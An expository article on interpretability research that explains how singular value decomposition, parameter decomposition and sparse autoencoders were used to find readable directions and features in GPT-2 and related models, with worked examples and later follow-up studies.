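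Most interpretability methods run a model on a large amount of text and record its activations, so the findings depend on the text. Weights are the same for every input, and researchers can study them without running the model. Millidge and Black compared this to checking a program's source code before running it, and hoped it could become a first defence against harmful behaviour that needs little compute. They acknowledged that weights show only what a model could do to an input, not what it does to a particular one. They also thought weights would probably reveal a model's average behaviour but not its extremes, which may matter most for alignment.

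### Reading, scaling and writing

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector. The SVD rewrites the matrix as a sum of terms, which makes the output a sum as well:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Wx = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each term reads how far the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that by the singular value σ, and writes the product along another direction u. The read directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the write directions. The terms run from the largest singular value to the smallest, so an input of a given length produces the largest output when it lies along the first term's read direction. Textbooks call the two sets left and right singular vectors, but which set is which depends on whether the input stands to the left or the right of the matrix.

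One reader of the post doubted that the SVD could reveal anything interesting about a network, because they had learned to think of it as a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation. The reader withdrew the objection after a participant at EleutherAI explained the SVD in terms of reading and writing.

Millidge and Black studied the OV matrices of attention heads, which determine what each head writes to the residual stream, and the two matrices in an MLP layer, one of which reads from the stream while the other writes to it. In GPT2-medium, their main example, the stream has 1,024 dimensions, but each head compresses what it reads to 64 numbers. Its OV matrix therefore has rank 64, meaning that only 64 terms have a singular value above zero. Each MLP matrix has close to 1,024 such terms.

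The method has five steps:

1. Choose the OV matrix of one head, or one of the two matrices in an MLP layer.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Take a singular vector that lies in the residual stream. This is a write direction for an OV matrix or the second MLP matrix, and a read direction for the first MLP matrix.
4. Multiply the vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores.
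5. List the tokens with the highest scores and look for a theme, then do the same for the lowest scores.

The fourth step is the same as in the logit lens, except that it decodes a direction in the weights instead of an activation.

### An example with fire and ice

Suppose a model has a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of only four tokens, with these vectors:

fire = (2, 1), flame = (2, −1), ice = (−2, 1), frost = (−2, −1)

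One of its heads has an OV matrix with the rows (3, 4) and (−0.8, 0.6). The SVD of this matrix has two terms:

| Term | Reads along | Singular value | Writes along |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (1, 0) |
| Second | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (0, 1) |

A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the write direction. For the first term, "fire" and "flame" score 2, and "ice" and "frost" score −2, so the direction runs from cold to hot. For the second term, "fire" and "ice" score 1, and "flame" and "frost" score −1. These groups have no obvious theme, so a person would label the second direction uninterpretable.

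For the input (1, 2), the first term reads 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and writes 11 along (1, 0). The second reads −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 and writes 0.4 along (0, 1). The output is (11, 0.4), which strongly favours "fire" and "flame". The input (−1, −2) gives (−11, −0.4), which favours "frost" and "ice". So a single term can favour either pair, depending on the sign of what it reads.

The choice of which end of a direction to call positive is arbitrary. Reversing both directions of a term leaves the matrix unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, so Millidge and Black looked at both ends of each direction.

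They found a similar opposed pair in head 3 of layer 22 in GPT2-medium, with fire at one end and ice at the other. They thought such pairs made sense because a text about one topic is rarely about the other, so the two would seldom interfere. They suspected that residual stream activations also contained such pairs but had not checked.

### What the lists contained

Many heads had a broad subject that their singular vectors divided into narrower ones. Head 10 of layer 22 dealt with writing and media, with separate directions for written things, recordings, newspapers and Twitter. Another head in the same layer dealt with places, though one of its directions was about computer operating systems. A head in layer 19 dealt with law, including lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. MLP layers covered a wider mixture of subjects. Their directions stayed readable further down the list than those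 of the heads, in some cases beyond the 50th, but no longer made sense by about the 100th.

The first singular vector was usually an exception. It often had the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. A reader later noticed "GoldMagikarp" at the rare end and confirmed that it was very infrequent.

Themes were less common in the early layers, and by about layer 5 most directions were unreadable. Some of the readable ones were about grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly" or fragments of words. Others were loose associations, such as words one might find in a sports report.

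Millidge and Black took the idea of translating weights into tokens from *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022), which showed how to do this for all the main weights of a transformer. Dar and colleagues treated the OV matrix, for example, as a table of how attending to one token changes the scores of others. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge film reviews and found that the changes in its weights translated into words that express opinions about films.

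Dar and colleagues examined MLP weights one neuron at a time. After trying their code, Millidge and Black called the headline results cherry-picked, because most neurons gave a jumble of tokens. Dar and colleagues also wrote each head's OV matrix as a sum of one-direction terms, one for each of the head's 64 internal coordinates. Millidge and Black instead used the SVD to choose the terms. They considered the resulting token lists far clearer, although they did not count how many neurons would have passed the same test.

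### How many directions could people read?

Millidge and Black judged about 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers to be highly interpretable. For a more systematic count, they spent about six hours labelling 960 directions, the first 40 from the first MLP matrix in each of GPT2-medium's 24 layers. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme. They rejected directions with two clear themes, and usually rejected vague ones too.

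The share of readable directions rose almost steadily from early to later layers. Within a layer, the first direction was usually unreadable, the middle ones were the clearest, and the last ones became harder to read. Some of the rejected directions had two themes, which was evidence that singular vectors, like neurons, can be polysemantic.

As a control, they applied the method to matrices of random numbers and found no themes. This was a useful check because people who look for patterns can find them in almost anything. It is less informative about whether singular vectors are special. A random matrix writes in random directions, while a trained one writes in directions that affect the model's predictions, so other directions from the trained matrix might also have had themes. Random mixtures of a matrix's own singular vectors would have been a stricter control.

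### GPT-3 as a labeller

Labelling the directions by hand was too slow for larger models. Millidge and Black estimated that the first 50 directions of every OV matrix would take about 100 hours for GPT2-medium and 330 hours for GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They used GPT-3 instead, as Conjecture's first agenda had proposed.

Millidge and Black used text-davinci-002 because the original davinci often generated more lists of tokens instead of answering the question. The prompt presented the task as a verbal aptitude test and included several solved examples. GPT-3 was very sensitive to the examples. If too many of the example lists had themes, it made up themes for meaningless lists, and if one example was about fire, it tended to label other lists as being about fire. It was also very confident when wrong and gave the same answer at higher temperatures, which Millidge and Black attributed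 to the mode collapse janus had described.

They reduced GPT-3's tendency to invent themes by prompting it a second time to check whether each proposed theme fitted the list. A direction counted as interpretable only if GPT-3 produced a theme that passed this check. They tested the first 30 directions of both MLP matrices in every layer of GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large, about 4,300 in total.

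The results were similar for the three sizes. The share of readable directions was often 40 to 50% in early layers and 80 to 90% in later ones, which agreed with the hand labels. But GPT-3 found 70 to 80% of directions readable at every position from the first to the 30th, whereas people had found the first direction unreadable and the later ones increasingly difficult. Millidge and Black called this a "major inconsistency" and did not explain it.

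The prompts may be part of the explanation. The first solved example listed 15 very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and several punctuation marks, and gave the answer that most were prepositions, though only five were. The first singular vector often produced this kind of list. Human labellers had marked such lists unreadable, but the prompt taught GPT-3 to accept them. The decline among later directions may also have been harder to see in GPT-3's labels because they stopped at the 30th direction, while the hand labels went up to the 40th.

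Another example shows how much the results depended on the labellers' threshold for a theme. The second prompt gave GPT-3 a list that included "balloon", "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA", the American aviation regulator, and described the words as having nothing in common. Ten of the 15 tokens (67%) relate to air or flight, just below the threshold.

Millidge and Black acknowledged that they had no correct labels to compare with, disagreed with some of their own earlier judgements, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's. They also expected GPT-3 to overestimate the share of readable directions even after the second check. They published their code and all of GPT-3's answers in an online notebook, so readers could inspect individual cases, which had not been possible with the polytope work.

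The experiment shows that a language model could produce plausible labels in bulk and that the later layers of GPT-2 contain many directions with a theme. The exact percentages are much less reliable than these two findings.

### Finding and removing a concept

Millidge and Black also tried to use the directions to find where a model processes a given subject. They converted a few words about the subject into a vector and compared it with every singular vector in the chosen layers. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites, and kept any singular vector that scored above 0.15.

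A query about fire found the fire direction in layer 22 and also returned directions for ice and rain, with strongly negative values. But the search was imprecise. Even using a direction's own top tokens as the query gave a similarity of only about 0.5, and the researchers did not know why.

To remove a concept, they subtracted its term from the matrix:

W_new = W − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

In the invented example, removing the first term leaves a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The input (1, 2) then gives (0, 0.4), so "fire" and "ice" both score 0.4 and the head no longer separates hot from cold. The calculation takes one line, whereas other methods of editing a model's knowledge needed optimisation to find the change.

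The researchers removed one term at a time from head 3 of layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The probability of "fire" fell much more when they removed the fire term than when they removed any other. Removing a term associated with ice made "fire" more likely. This shows that the labels describe something the head does, at least for this head and prompt.

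The edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Many layers seemed to do similar work, so removing a term from one layer did not stop the others from producing it. Millidge and Black thought they would need to combine several edits, but had not found a reliable way to do so. When a reader asked about removing every unreadable direction, or every readable one, they said they had not tried it and expected the damage to be too great to interpret.

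### Why did the method fail on query-key matrices?

Each attention head has a second important matrix, the query-key (QK) matrix, which determines how much attention one token pays to another. Before the softmax, the score for two positions i and j is

score = xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ

Millidge never managed to interpret the QK matrices. He and Black suggested that these matrices often deal with position and grammar instead of meaning. An induction head, for example, applies the same rule to every token in the vocabulary, so the highest-scoring tokens would have no common theme.

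This was a serious gap, because a head's OV matrix shows what it copies but not where it copies from, which the QK matrix determines. The failure also shows that the method can only find concepts that correspond to lists of words, so a direction with an unreadable list may still be meaningful.

### Are singular vectors the right parts?

The SVD always produces terms at right angles, ordered by size, whether or not the network uses its weights that way. Several readers doubted that the network does.

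One reader pointed out that singular vectors become arbitrary when their singular values are equal. If both values in the fire-and-ice example were 5, any two perpendicular write directions would describe the matrix equally well. The SVD might then return (0.6, 0.8), which gives "fire" a score of 2 and "flame" only 0.4, so the clear theme would be lost. When two values are merely close, a little noise in the weights can mix the directions in the same way. The reader thought nearly all the values in Millidge and Black's chart for an OV matrix were about 10 or about 0.

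Millidge and Black agreed with the mathematics but said their chart was misleading. It included the values beyond the 64th, which are practically zero and compressed the rest of the scale. They replaced it with a chart of the first 64 values, which declined gradually, and no two were close enough for them to expect serious mixing. This answers the objection for that matrix, but *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, the documentation for a version of the method in the widely used TransformerLens software library, still warns that numerical instability makes the results differ between devices.

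Another reader raised the problem of superposition. A matrix can have only as many singular vectors as its rank, but a network may store many more features in overlapping directions. With three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, the SVD would return two perpendicular directions and could match at most one feature. The reader suggested sparse coding, which can find more directions than there are dimensions. Millidge and Black accepted this and said Conjecture was already working on it. They hoped that networks store similar features close together, in which case a singular vector might be a useful average of them. They also conceded that the network might work with mixtures of singular vectors, and that their method could not rule this out.

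The SVD often finds directions with clear subjects in much simpler data too. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, applies the SVD to a table of how often each word appears in each document. One reader thought its results could mean that readable directions are no evidence of sophisticated processing, or that much of what people call understanding is simple statistics about which words occur together. The reader suggested that the loose associations in GPT-2's early layers might match the results of latent semantic analysis, while the later layers contained something more. Testing this would have shown how much the method revealed about GPT-2 beyond the statistics of its training text.

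The post also seemed to contradict the polytope lens. In September, Black and other Conjecture researchers had argued that directions alone cannot explain a network, but now he and Millidge said their results strongly supported the idea that features are directions. When a reader asked how the two views fit together, they replied that the new work did assume a purely linear picture, but that they were not committed to either view and were trying several.

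That was a reasonable attitude for a young research team, and both findings can be true. Matrices are linear, so analyzing them alone will find linear structure. The polytope work studied the nonlinear step between matrices, which the SVD leaves out. The same reader proposed measuring how much of the model's performance the linear picture could explain, for example by removing every direction associated with "fire" from the direct path to the output and testing the model on sentences that should end in that word. Millidge and Black liked the idea and said they would work along these lines.

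### Later work with singular vectors

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment. *Traveling Words* (2023) examined both the read and write directions of OV matrices, whereas Millidge and Black had considered only the write directions. It reports no readable heads in layer 0, one in layer 5, and nine out of twelve in layer 11, including one about jobs and industries. This agrees with the original finding about depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey, groups the method with the logit lens and the work of Dar and colleagues.

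Researchers then began to test which singular vectors a model needs. In *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi gave every singular vector in GPT2-small an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They trained these weights to keep the model's predictions on one task the same while using as few singular vectors as possible. In the best-known task, the model should complete a sentence like "Jerry and Mary went somewhere, and Mary gave something to" with "Jerry".

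With only about 9% of the directions, the model gave the same answer as the full model 77% of the time, though accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. In a number-comparison task, a similar reduction matched the full model only 33% of the time, so the selected directions left out a lot. They still did better than the same number of directions with the largest singular values. A direction's singular value is therefore a poor guide to its importance for a particular task.

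Ahmad and colleagues also included the QK matrices. The important directions were concentrated in heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task. They interpreted each direction by measuring how strongly it responded to words in real sentences. One direction in a single head separated people's names from verbs, another marked names in general, and a third responded almost only to the first token of a text. The third would be very hard to recognise from a list of vocabulary items. This supports Millidge and Black's suspicion that their difficulty with QK matrices came from translating directions into tokens. It does not show that the SVD finds the right directions, and Ahmad and colleagues said they had no formal justification for assuming that it does.

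*Small Singular Values Matter*, another NeurIPS 2025 paper, gives a further reason to study more than the directions with the largest singular values. It compares the singular values of trained language models with those expected from random matrices, on the theory that any difference must come from training. The largest values differed clearly, as expected, but so did the smallest. Removing the values that differed harmed predictions far more than removing those in the middle. Millidge and Black had interpreted the unreadable later directions as either unused or less important, and this result makes both explanations less likely for the directions with the very smallest values.

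In 2026, Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak proposed the SVD at ICML, another leading conference, as a general method that needs little computation. Their paper, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, pairs each singular vector that detects a pattern in an MLP layer's input with the vector the layer writes in response. It also measures how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction, which a list of tokens cannot show. In tests on GPT-2 models, the method took orders of magnitude less computation than methods that train an extra network to imitate the model.

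*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the SVD to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026), by researchers at Aquin Labs, adapts it for Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's open models, and cites Millidge and Black's post.

Automated labelling has also become stricter. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at ICML 2026, uses language models to describe when an individual weight matters and then checks each description on new text. It finds that 5 to 9% of weights are interpretable in ordinary models, and 17 to 35% in models trained to have few nonzero weights. These figures can't be directly compared with Millidge and Black's, because a single weight is a much smaller unit than a singular vector. But a description that predicts behaviour on new text is better evidence than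 a theme a labeller finds in a list of words.

### From singular vectors to parameter decomposition

Two of Conjecture's former interpretability researchers, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, later helped develop an alternative to the SVD. They and their colleagues wanted to divide a network into mechanisms, such as whatever part stores the fact that the sky is blue. A mechanism might involve several layers, but the SVD treats each matrix separately and ignores how the rest of the network uses its output.

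Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for splitting a network into parts. The parts must add up to the network's original parameters, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, learned the parts by training. For each input, it estimated how much every part contributed to the output, kept only the most important ones, and adjusted them until they could reproduce the output without the others.

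The method found the correct parts in three small artificial networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. One of these networks stored its features in superposition, which the SVD cannot separate, and another spread its computations over several layers. But every part was as large as the whole network, so a decomposition into 1,000 parts needed 1,000 times as much memory. The results also depended heavily on the training settings.

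*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the three requirements but made the method much cheaper. Each part became a single read direction and a single write direction in one matrix, as in the SVD:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Here the directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more terms than the matrix's rank. A second network learned to predict how important each part was for a given input, replacing the earlier estimates. The method tested these predictions by weakening the parts predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and checking whether the output stayed the same.

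Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a complete language model. Four of the eight researchers worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the others included Linda Linsefors, who had taken part in Conjecture's Refine programme. The team used part of the Pile to train a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about a fifth the size of GPT2-medium.

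Their main change was to replace some of the random tests with adversarial ones. Each part gets an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token, and the test multiplies the part by a number m between g and 1. If three parts have importances of 1, 0 and 0, the output should stay almost the same for multipliers of (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0.3, 0.8). The method searches for the multipliers that change the output most and trains the parts to keep it stable under them. This exposes parts that cancel each other out. If one part raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3, so the method has to count both as important.

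The researchers found 9,972 active parts in the model's 24 matrices. On average, 205 of them mattered for any one token. When the researchers allowed the method more parts than it needed, it left the extra ones unused. Methods that decompose activations tend instead to use extra capacity to split general features into ever narrower ones.

The clearest advance over Millidge and Black's results was in attention. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the query and key matrices separately and studied which parts of one interacted with which parts of the other. One pair of parts directed attention to the most recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the query part greatly reduced that attention, while removing others had little effect. Another query part responded to forms of the verb "to be" and interacted with key parts that responded to "there" and "it", as in "there is". Here too, the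 researchers identified the parts by the text that activated them instead of by lists of vocabulary items.

The decomposition is far from a complete explanation. With only the important parts active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Its output held up fairly well after 20 steps of the search for damaging multipliers, but after 320 steps it no longer resembled the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much resistance a decomposition needs, since a long search may exploit faint effects that never matter in practice. Their diagrams show which parts influence each other but not how the nonlinear steps combine them, the problem the polytope lens had tried to address.

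They also tried Millidge and Black's idea of editing a model by hand. They found a part that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They also trained a small conventional update to do the same thing. With 947 examples, the trained update had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only ten, it did less harm than the manual edit to the surrounding text but more to text in general. The researchers said they picked this task because the model had a few parts devoted entirely to emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

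The forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. The paper is more cautious and lists applying the method to larger models as future work. So far, the evidence comes from a network smaller than any of the GPT-2 models Millidge and Black examined, although their method set much looser requirements for the parts it found.

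## How did the interpretability team arrive at sparse autoencoders?

Before Sharkey and Braun tried to decompose parameters, they and Millidge tried to decompose activations. In December 2022, while still at Conjecture, the three described a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* showed that this simple method could recover overlapping features from artificial data. The results for a real language model were inconclusive, but other researchers soon got better results, and sparse autoencoders became a popular interpretability method.

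### From one active feature to several

Each of the team's earlier projects had revealed half of the problem. In the polytope paper, Black and colleagues sorted activations into clusters. They noted that this amounts to using a dictionary in which only one item can be active at a time, and they would have preferred to allow more. Suppose a layer represents ten features, and each input contains exactly two of them. Clustering needs a separate cluster for each of the 45 possible pairs, while a dictionary that allows two active items needs only ten items.

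The SVD has the opposite limitation. Its terms add together freely, but there are too few of them. Alongside the SVD work, the team pursued sparse coding, which seemed likely to avoid both problems.

Anthropic's paper on superposition, published in September 2022, had named the same goal. It proposed three strategies: build models without superposition, find the overlapping directions in existing models, or change models just enough to make those directions easier to find. In November, Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarised discussions about these strategies among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic's researchers hoped for what they called enumerative safety, which meant listing every feature in a network and checking that none broke a given rule.

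The Conjecture team thought researchers were blaming superposition for too much. Even a complete list of directions would miss anything the network represented through the length of an activation. Some researchers also suspected that networks contained dense tangles of correlations with no clean features.

### How the method works

Sparse coding assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features from a much longer list:

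x = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + a_G F_G

Here x is an activation made up of h numbers, the F's are G feature directions, and the strengths a are nearly all zero. A researcher can record x but doesn't know the directions or the strengths. If G is larger than h, many different combinations of directions could produce the same activation, so the problem has a useful answer only because few features are active at once.

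Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used an autoencoder with a single hidden layer. It first computes a list of J codes, one for each item in its dictionary, then uses them to rebuild the activation:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

The columns of D are the dictionary items, each of length one. The ReLU lets most of the codes be exactly zero. Training adjusts W, b and D together to reduce this loss:

L = (1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) Σ|cⱼ|

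The first part of the loss measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second part, called an L1 penalty, increases with the total size of the codes, and α sets its weight. Neither part uses the true features.

The three directions A, B and C from the earlier example of superposition show why the penalty is necessary. They lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, so A + B + C = 0. Suppose only A is present and the activation is (1, 0). The table uses a simplified loss, the squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of the codes:

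| Codes for A, B, C | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of codes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first two rows rebuild the activation perfectly, so without a penalty, training does not favor the correct answer. With the penalty, the correct item scores much better, but its best code is 0.9 instead of 1, because weakening the code slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Raising the penalty weight pushes the code further below 1, and at a weight of 2 or more, the loss is lowest when every item is off.

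### A test with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the researchers could not check a dictionary against them. Instead, they made artificial activations from features they had chosen. For the features, they drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, twice as many as could fit at right angles. Each activation contained five features on average, with strengths between 0 and 1, and some features were much more common than others.

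They also wanted some features to tend to occur together, as features for fur and paws might. A reader pointed out, and the researchers agreed, that the procedure only correlated the features' probabilities. Once those were fixed, the presence of one feature gave no information about another. This made the test easier than real text, and the difference later mattered.

To score a dictionary, they took each true feature, found the learned item most similar to it, and averaged the similarities:

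MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g maxⱼ cos(Dⱼ, F_g)

MMCS, or mean max cosine similarity, is the average of each true feature's highest cosine similarity to any learned item. For example, if the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned items are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the highest similarities are 0.8 and 1, which gives a score of 0.9. Reordering or duplicating the learned items, or adding items that match no true feature, doesn't change the score.

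With a dictionary of 512 items and a penalty α between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the true features. Too many items became active below that range, and too few above it. The researchers and some colleagues they asked had half expected the autoencoder to rebuild the data well using the wrong directions. Dictionaries up to eight times the correct size also recovered nearly all the features, which was encouraging because the correct size for a real model is unknown.

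Larger dictionaries seemed to need a higher α, so the researchers had to search for both settings at once. This was partly because their loss divided the penalty by the dictionary size, J. Doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each code, and α had to double to compensate. A reader guessed this in the comments. Sharkey later called dividing by J "pretty silly" and credited Logan Smith, who worked on the follow-up project, with identifying the problem.

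### Choosing the settings without the answer

The researchers needed a way to recognize a good dictionary for real activations without knowing the features. They found three signs that worked reasonably well on the artificial data.

One was the number of dead items, which had stopped responding to any input. These appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. At the correct dictionary size, the highest penalty that produced no dead items was 0.177, well inside the good range.

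The two parts of the loss also indicated how good the recovery was. As α increased, both stayed nearly level before changing sharply, and recovery was best where the level stretches overlapped. This was more useful for choosing the penalty than for choosing the dictionary size.

The researchers also compared dictionaries of different sizes. Two dictionaries should agree if both have found the true features, but if both are wrong they will probably differ. The researchers wrote that a dictionary that is too small will learn combinations of features that tend to occur together, or only the most common features.

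### What happened on a language model

The team then applied the method to its own six-layer transformer, which had 31 million parameters. The model's residual stream had 256 dimensions, and each MLP layer had 1,024 neurons. The researchers tried dictionaries with up to 102,400 items on the MLP activations.

None of the three signs was clear. Even the largest dictionary had no dead items, the loss had no obvious peak to indicate the right size, and the similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. Conjecture's possible explanations included dictionaries that were still too small, too little training, noise in the activations, and features that don't correspond to a single fixed direction. Readers added that the artificial data had too little superposition to resemble a real model, and the researchers accepted this.

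The lack of dead items might have meant that even the largest dictionary was too small. In that case, the model had over 100,000 features, or more than 400 for each dimension of its residual stream. The researchers called the evidence very weak, but said that if it was right, extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them. They thought it might be better to build models without superposition.

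In a later review of the post, Sharkey regretted publishing the 100,000 figure because many people had taken it too seriously despite the warnings. He strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained long enough. That weakens the cost argument too, since an undertrained dictionary is weak evidence of how many features a model has.

### The team's other posts

The researchers were studying several other parts of neural networks at the same time. Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm* analysed the normalisation step that Nanda had cited two months earlier in objecting to the polytope lens. The step's main operation divides a vector by its length and, combined with stretching and shifting, can separate or merge inputs.

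For example, suppose a network multiplies the first coordinate of points on a circle by 5. The point (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 0.8), and normalising it (dividing by its length) gives about (0.97, 0.26). This moves most points near the left or right edge of the circle, so a network could use it to turn a continuous temperature into "hot" or "cold". Adding 2 to the first coordinate instead turns (1, 0) and (−1, 0) into (3, 0) and (1, 0), which both become (1, 0) after normalisation, while (0, 1) becomes about (0.89, 0.45). Folding the circle this way could group very hot and very cold temperatures together, separate from ordinary ones.

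Small networks whose only nonlinear step was normalisation learned to separate two intertwined spirals and the alternating sections of a divided sphere. These toy examples showed what normalisation can do, but not how much a large language model uses it. One reader wanted networks without it, and a LessWrong post in August 2024 reported removing it from GPT-2 with an hour of further training.

The team also wanted to publish shorter pieces more often. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) began a series on the broad statistics of language models, and *Basic facts about language models during training* followed on 21 February. The second post used Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI had trained on the same data in the same order. The researchers examined five of these models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, at 142 points during training.

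The weights began with a bell-shaped distribution, but most weight matrices soon had many more extreme values than a bell curve would. In the MLP layers, this happened within the first few thousand of roughly 140,000 training steps. The matrices that produce the attention output changed much less.

The researchers also repeated the SVD experiment on Pythia. Many singular vectors still gave readable lists of tokens, though the lists were less clean than in GPT-2. The lists approached their final contents only late in training, and directions kept changing meaning even after they became readable. This is another reason to doubt that singular vectors are stable parts of a network, although the researchers considered that the models' representations might have drifted.

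EleutherAI contributed models or data to some of this work but not all of it:

| Project | Models | Material from EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope lens | InceptionV1, GPT-2 | Text from the Pile |
| Singular vectors | GPT-2 | None mentioned |
| Normalisation | Small toy networks | None mentioned |
| Sparse autoencoders | Conjecture's own transformer | The Pile's Wikipedia section, as training text |
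| Statistics during training | Pythia | The models and text from the Pile |

In November, the team had asked for a shared set of open models of various sizes, with many saved checkpoints and a record of the training data. Pythia provided much of this. One of its designers commented that the February post was exactly what they had hoped people would do with the models, and offered to arrange a collaboration with EleutherAI. Readers also asked whether new models would learn faster if their initial weights followed the distribution found in trained models, and Conjecture's *Addendum* pursued the question.

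### How others extended the method

Other researchers could read about the autoencoder but could not run Conjecture's proprietary code. In June 2023, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reported a successful replication of the artificial-data experiment and released public code for it. Sharkey had answered the replicators' questions. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also reproduced the result, so it did not depend on anything specific to Conjecture's systems.

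Results on language models took longer. An April update reported promising results for extremely small models. By July, one LessWrong post had tentatively claimed more than 600 monosemantic features in a small model, and another had reported that sparse coding found more interpretable features than alternative methods, based on scores from a language model.

The formal paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, appeared in September 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on activations from the residual stream and from MLP and attention layers. Sharkey supervised the project and was the last author. EleutherAI lists the paper among its own, so its published research now included a method that Conjecture had developed with closed code.

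Huben and colleagues measured interpretability with an automated procedure from OpenAI. Roughly, one language model describes what a feature responds to, and the score depends on how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. The autoencoder's features scored higher on average than single neurons or the directions that other decomposition methods found. They could also pinpoint the features involved in a particular task more precisely than with other methods. In a few case studies, changing a feature had predictable effects on the model's output.

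Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* at about the same time. They trained autoencoders on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, whereas Conjecture had stored about 15 million activations. The Anthropic dictionaries ranged from 512 to about 131,000 items, and the team also reported that the features were fairly easy to interpret. Together, the two teams showed that Conjecture's disappointing language-model results were not caused by a basic flaw in the method.

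### How much of this was Conjecture's idea?

Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders both predated Conjecture's work. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge cited Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on sparse coding, and Makhzani and Frey had described a type of sparse autoencoder by 2014. A textbook by Wright and Ma already contained a proof that minimising an L1 penalty can recover sparse combinations of features. In 2022, Whittington and colleagues showed that autoencoders find the true features under certain conditions, including that the codes are sparse and non-negative. Conjecture's experiment met both of those conditions.

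Anthropic was also applying the idea to superposition. In September, it had recommended looking for the overlapping directions. When the post came out, an Anthropic researcher commented that the company had been working on very similar autoencoders and was focusing on improving the training and on real data. Bricken had also commented on Conjecture's draft, so the two groups knew something of each other's work.

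Conjecture can reasonably claim credit for the early public demonstration that a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty was enough, without a specialised algorithm. Later papers give it that credit. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), for instance, cites the 2022 post first for the approach, ahead of the two papers from 2023. Sharkey thought the post had probably saved this line of research only 0.1 to 4 months.

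### Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

The early successes relied mainly on features that people could interpret. Researchers later tested whether the network really used these features, and the results were less favourable.

Correlated features cause one of the main problems with sparse autoencoders. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder with fewer items than there are true features mixes correlated features together, which they attribute to the reconstruction part of the loss. To see how this can happen, suppose a second feature appears in half of the inputs that contain the first and in no others, so the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. If the autoencoder has one item and gives the same output each time, its best output is (1, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.25. The true first feature, (1, 0), gives errors of 0 and 1, or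 0.5 on average, so the autoencoder does better by learning a mixture.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had predicted in 2022 that dictionaries that were too small would learn such combinations, and they treated this as a sign that a dictionary was the wrong size. Chanin and colleagues think that autoencoders for large language models are almost certainly too small and that the features are almost certainly correlated. If so, the problem affects most practical uses of the method.

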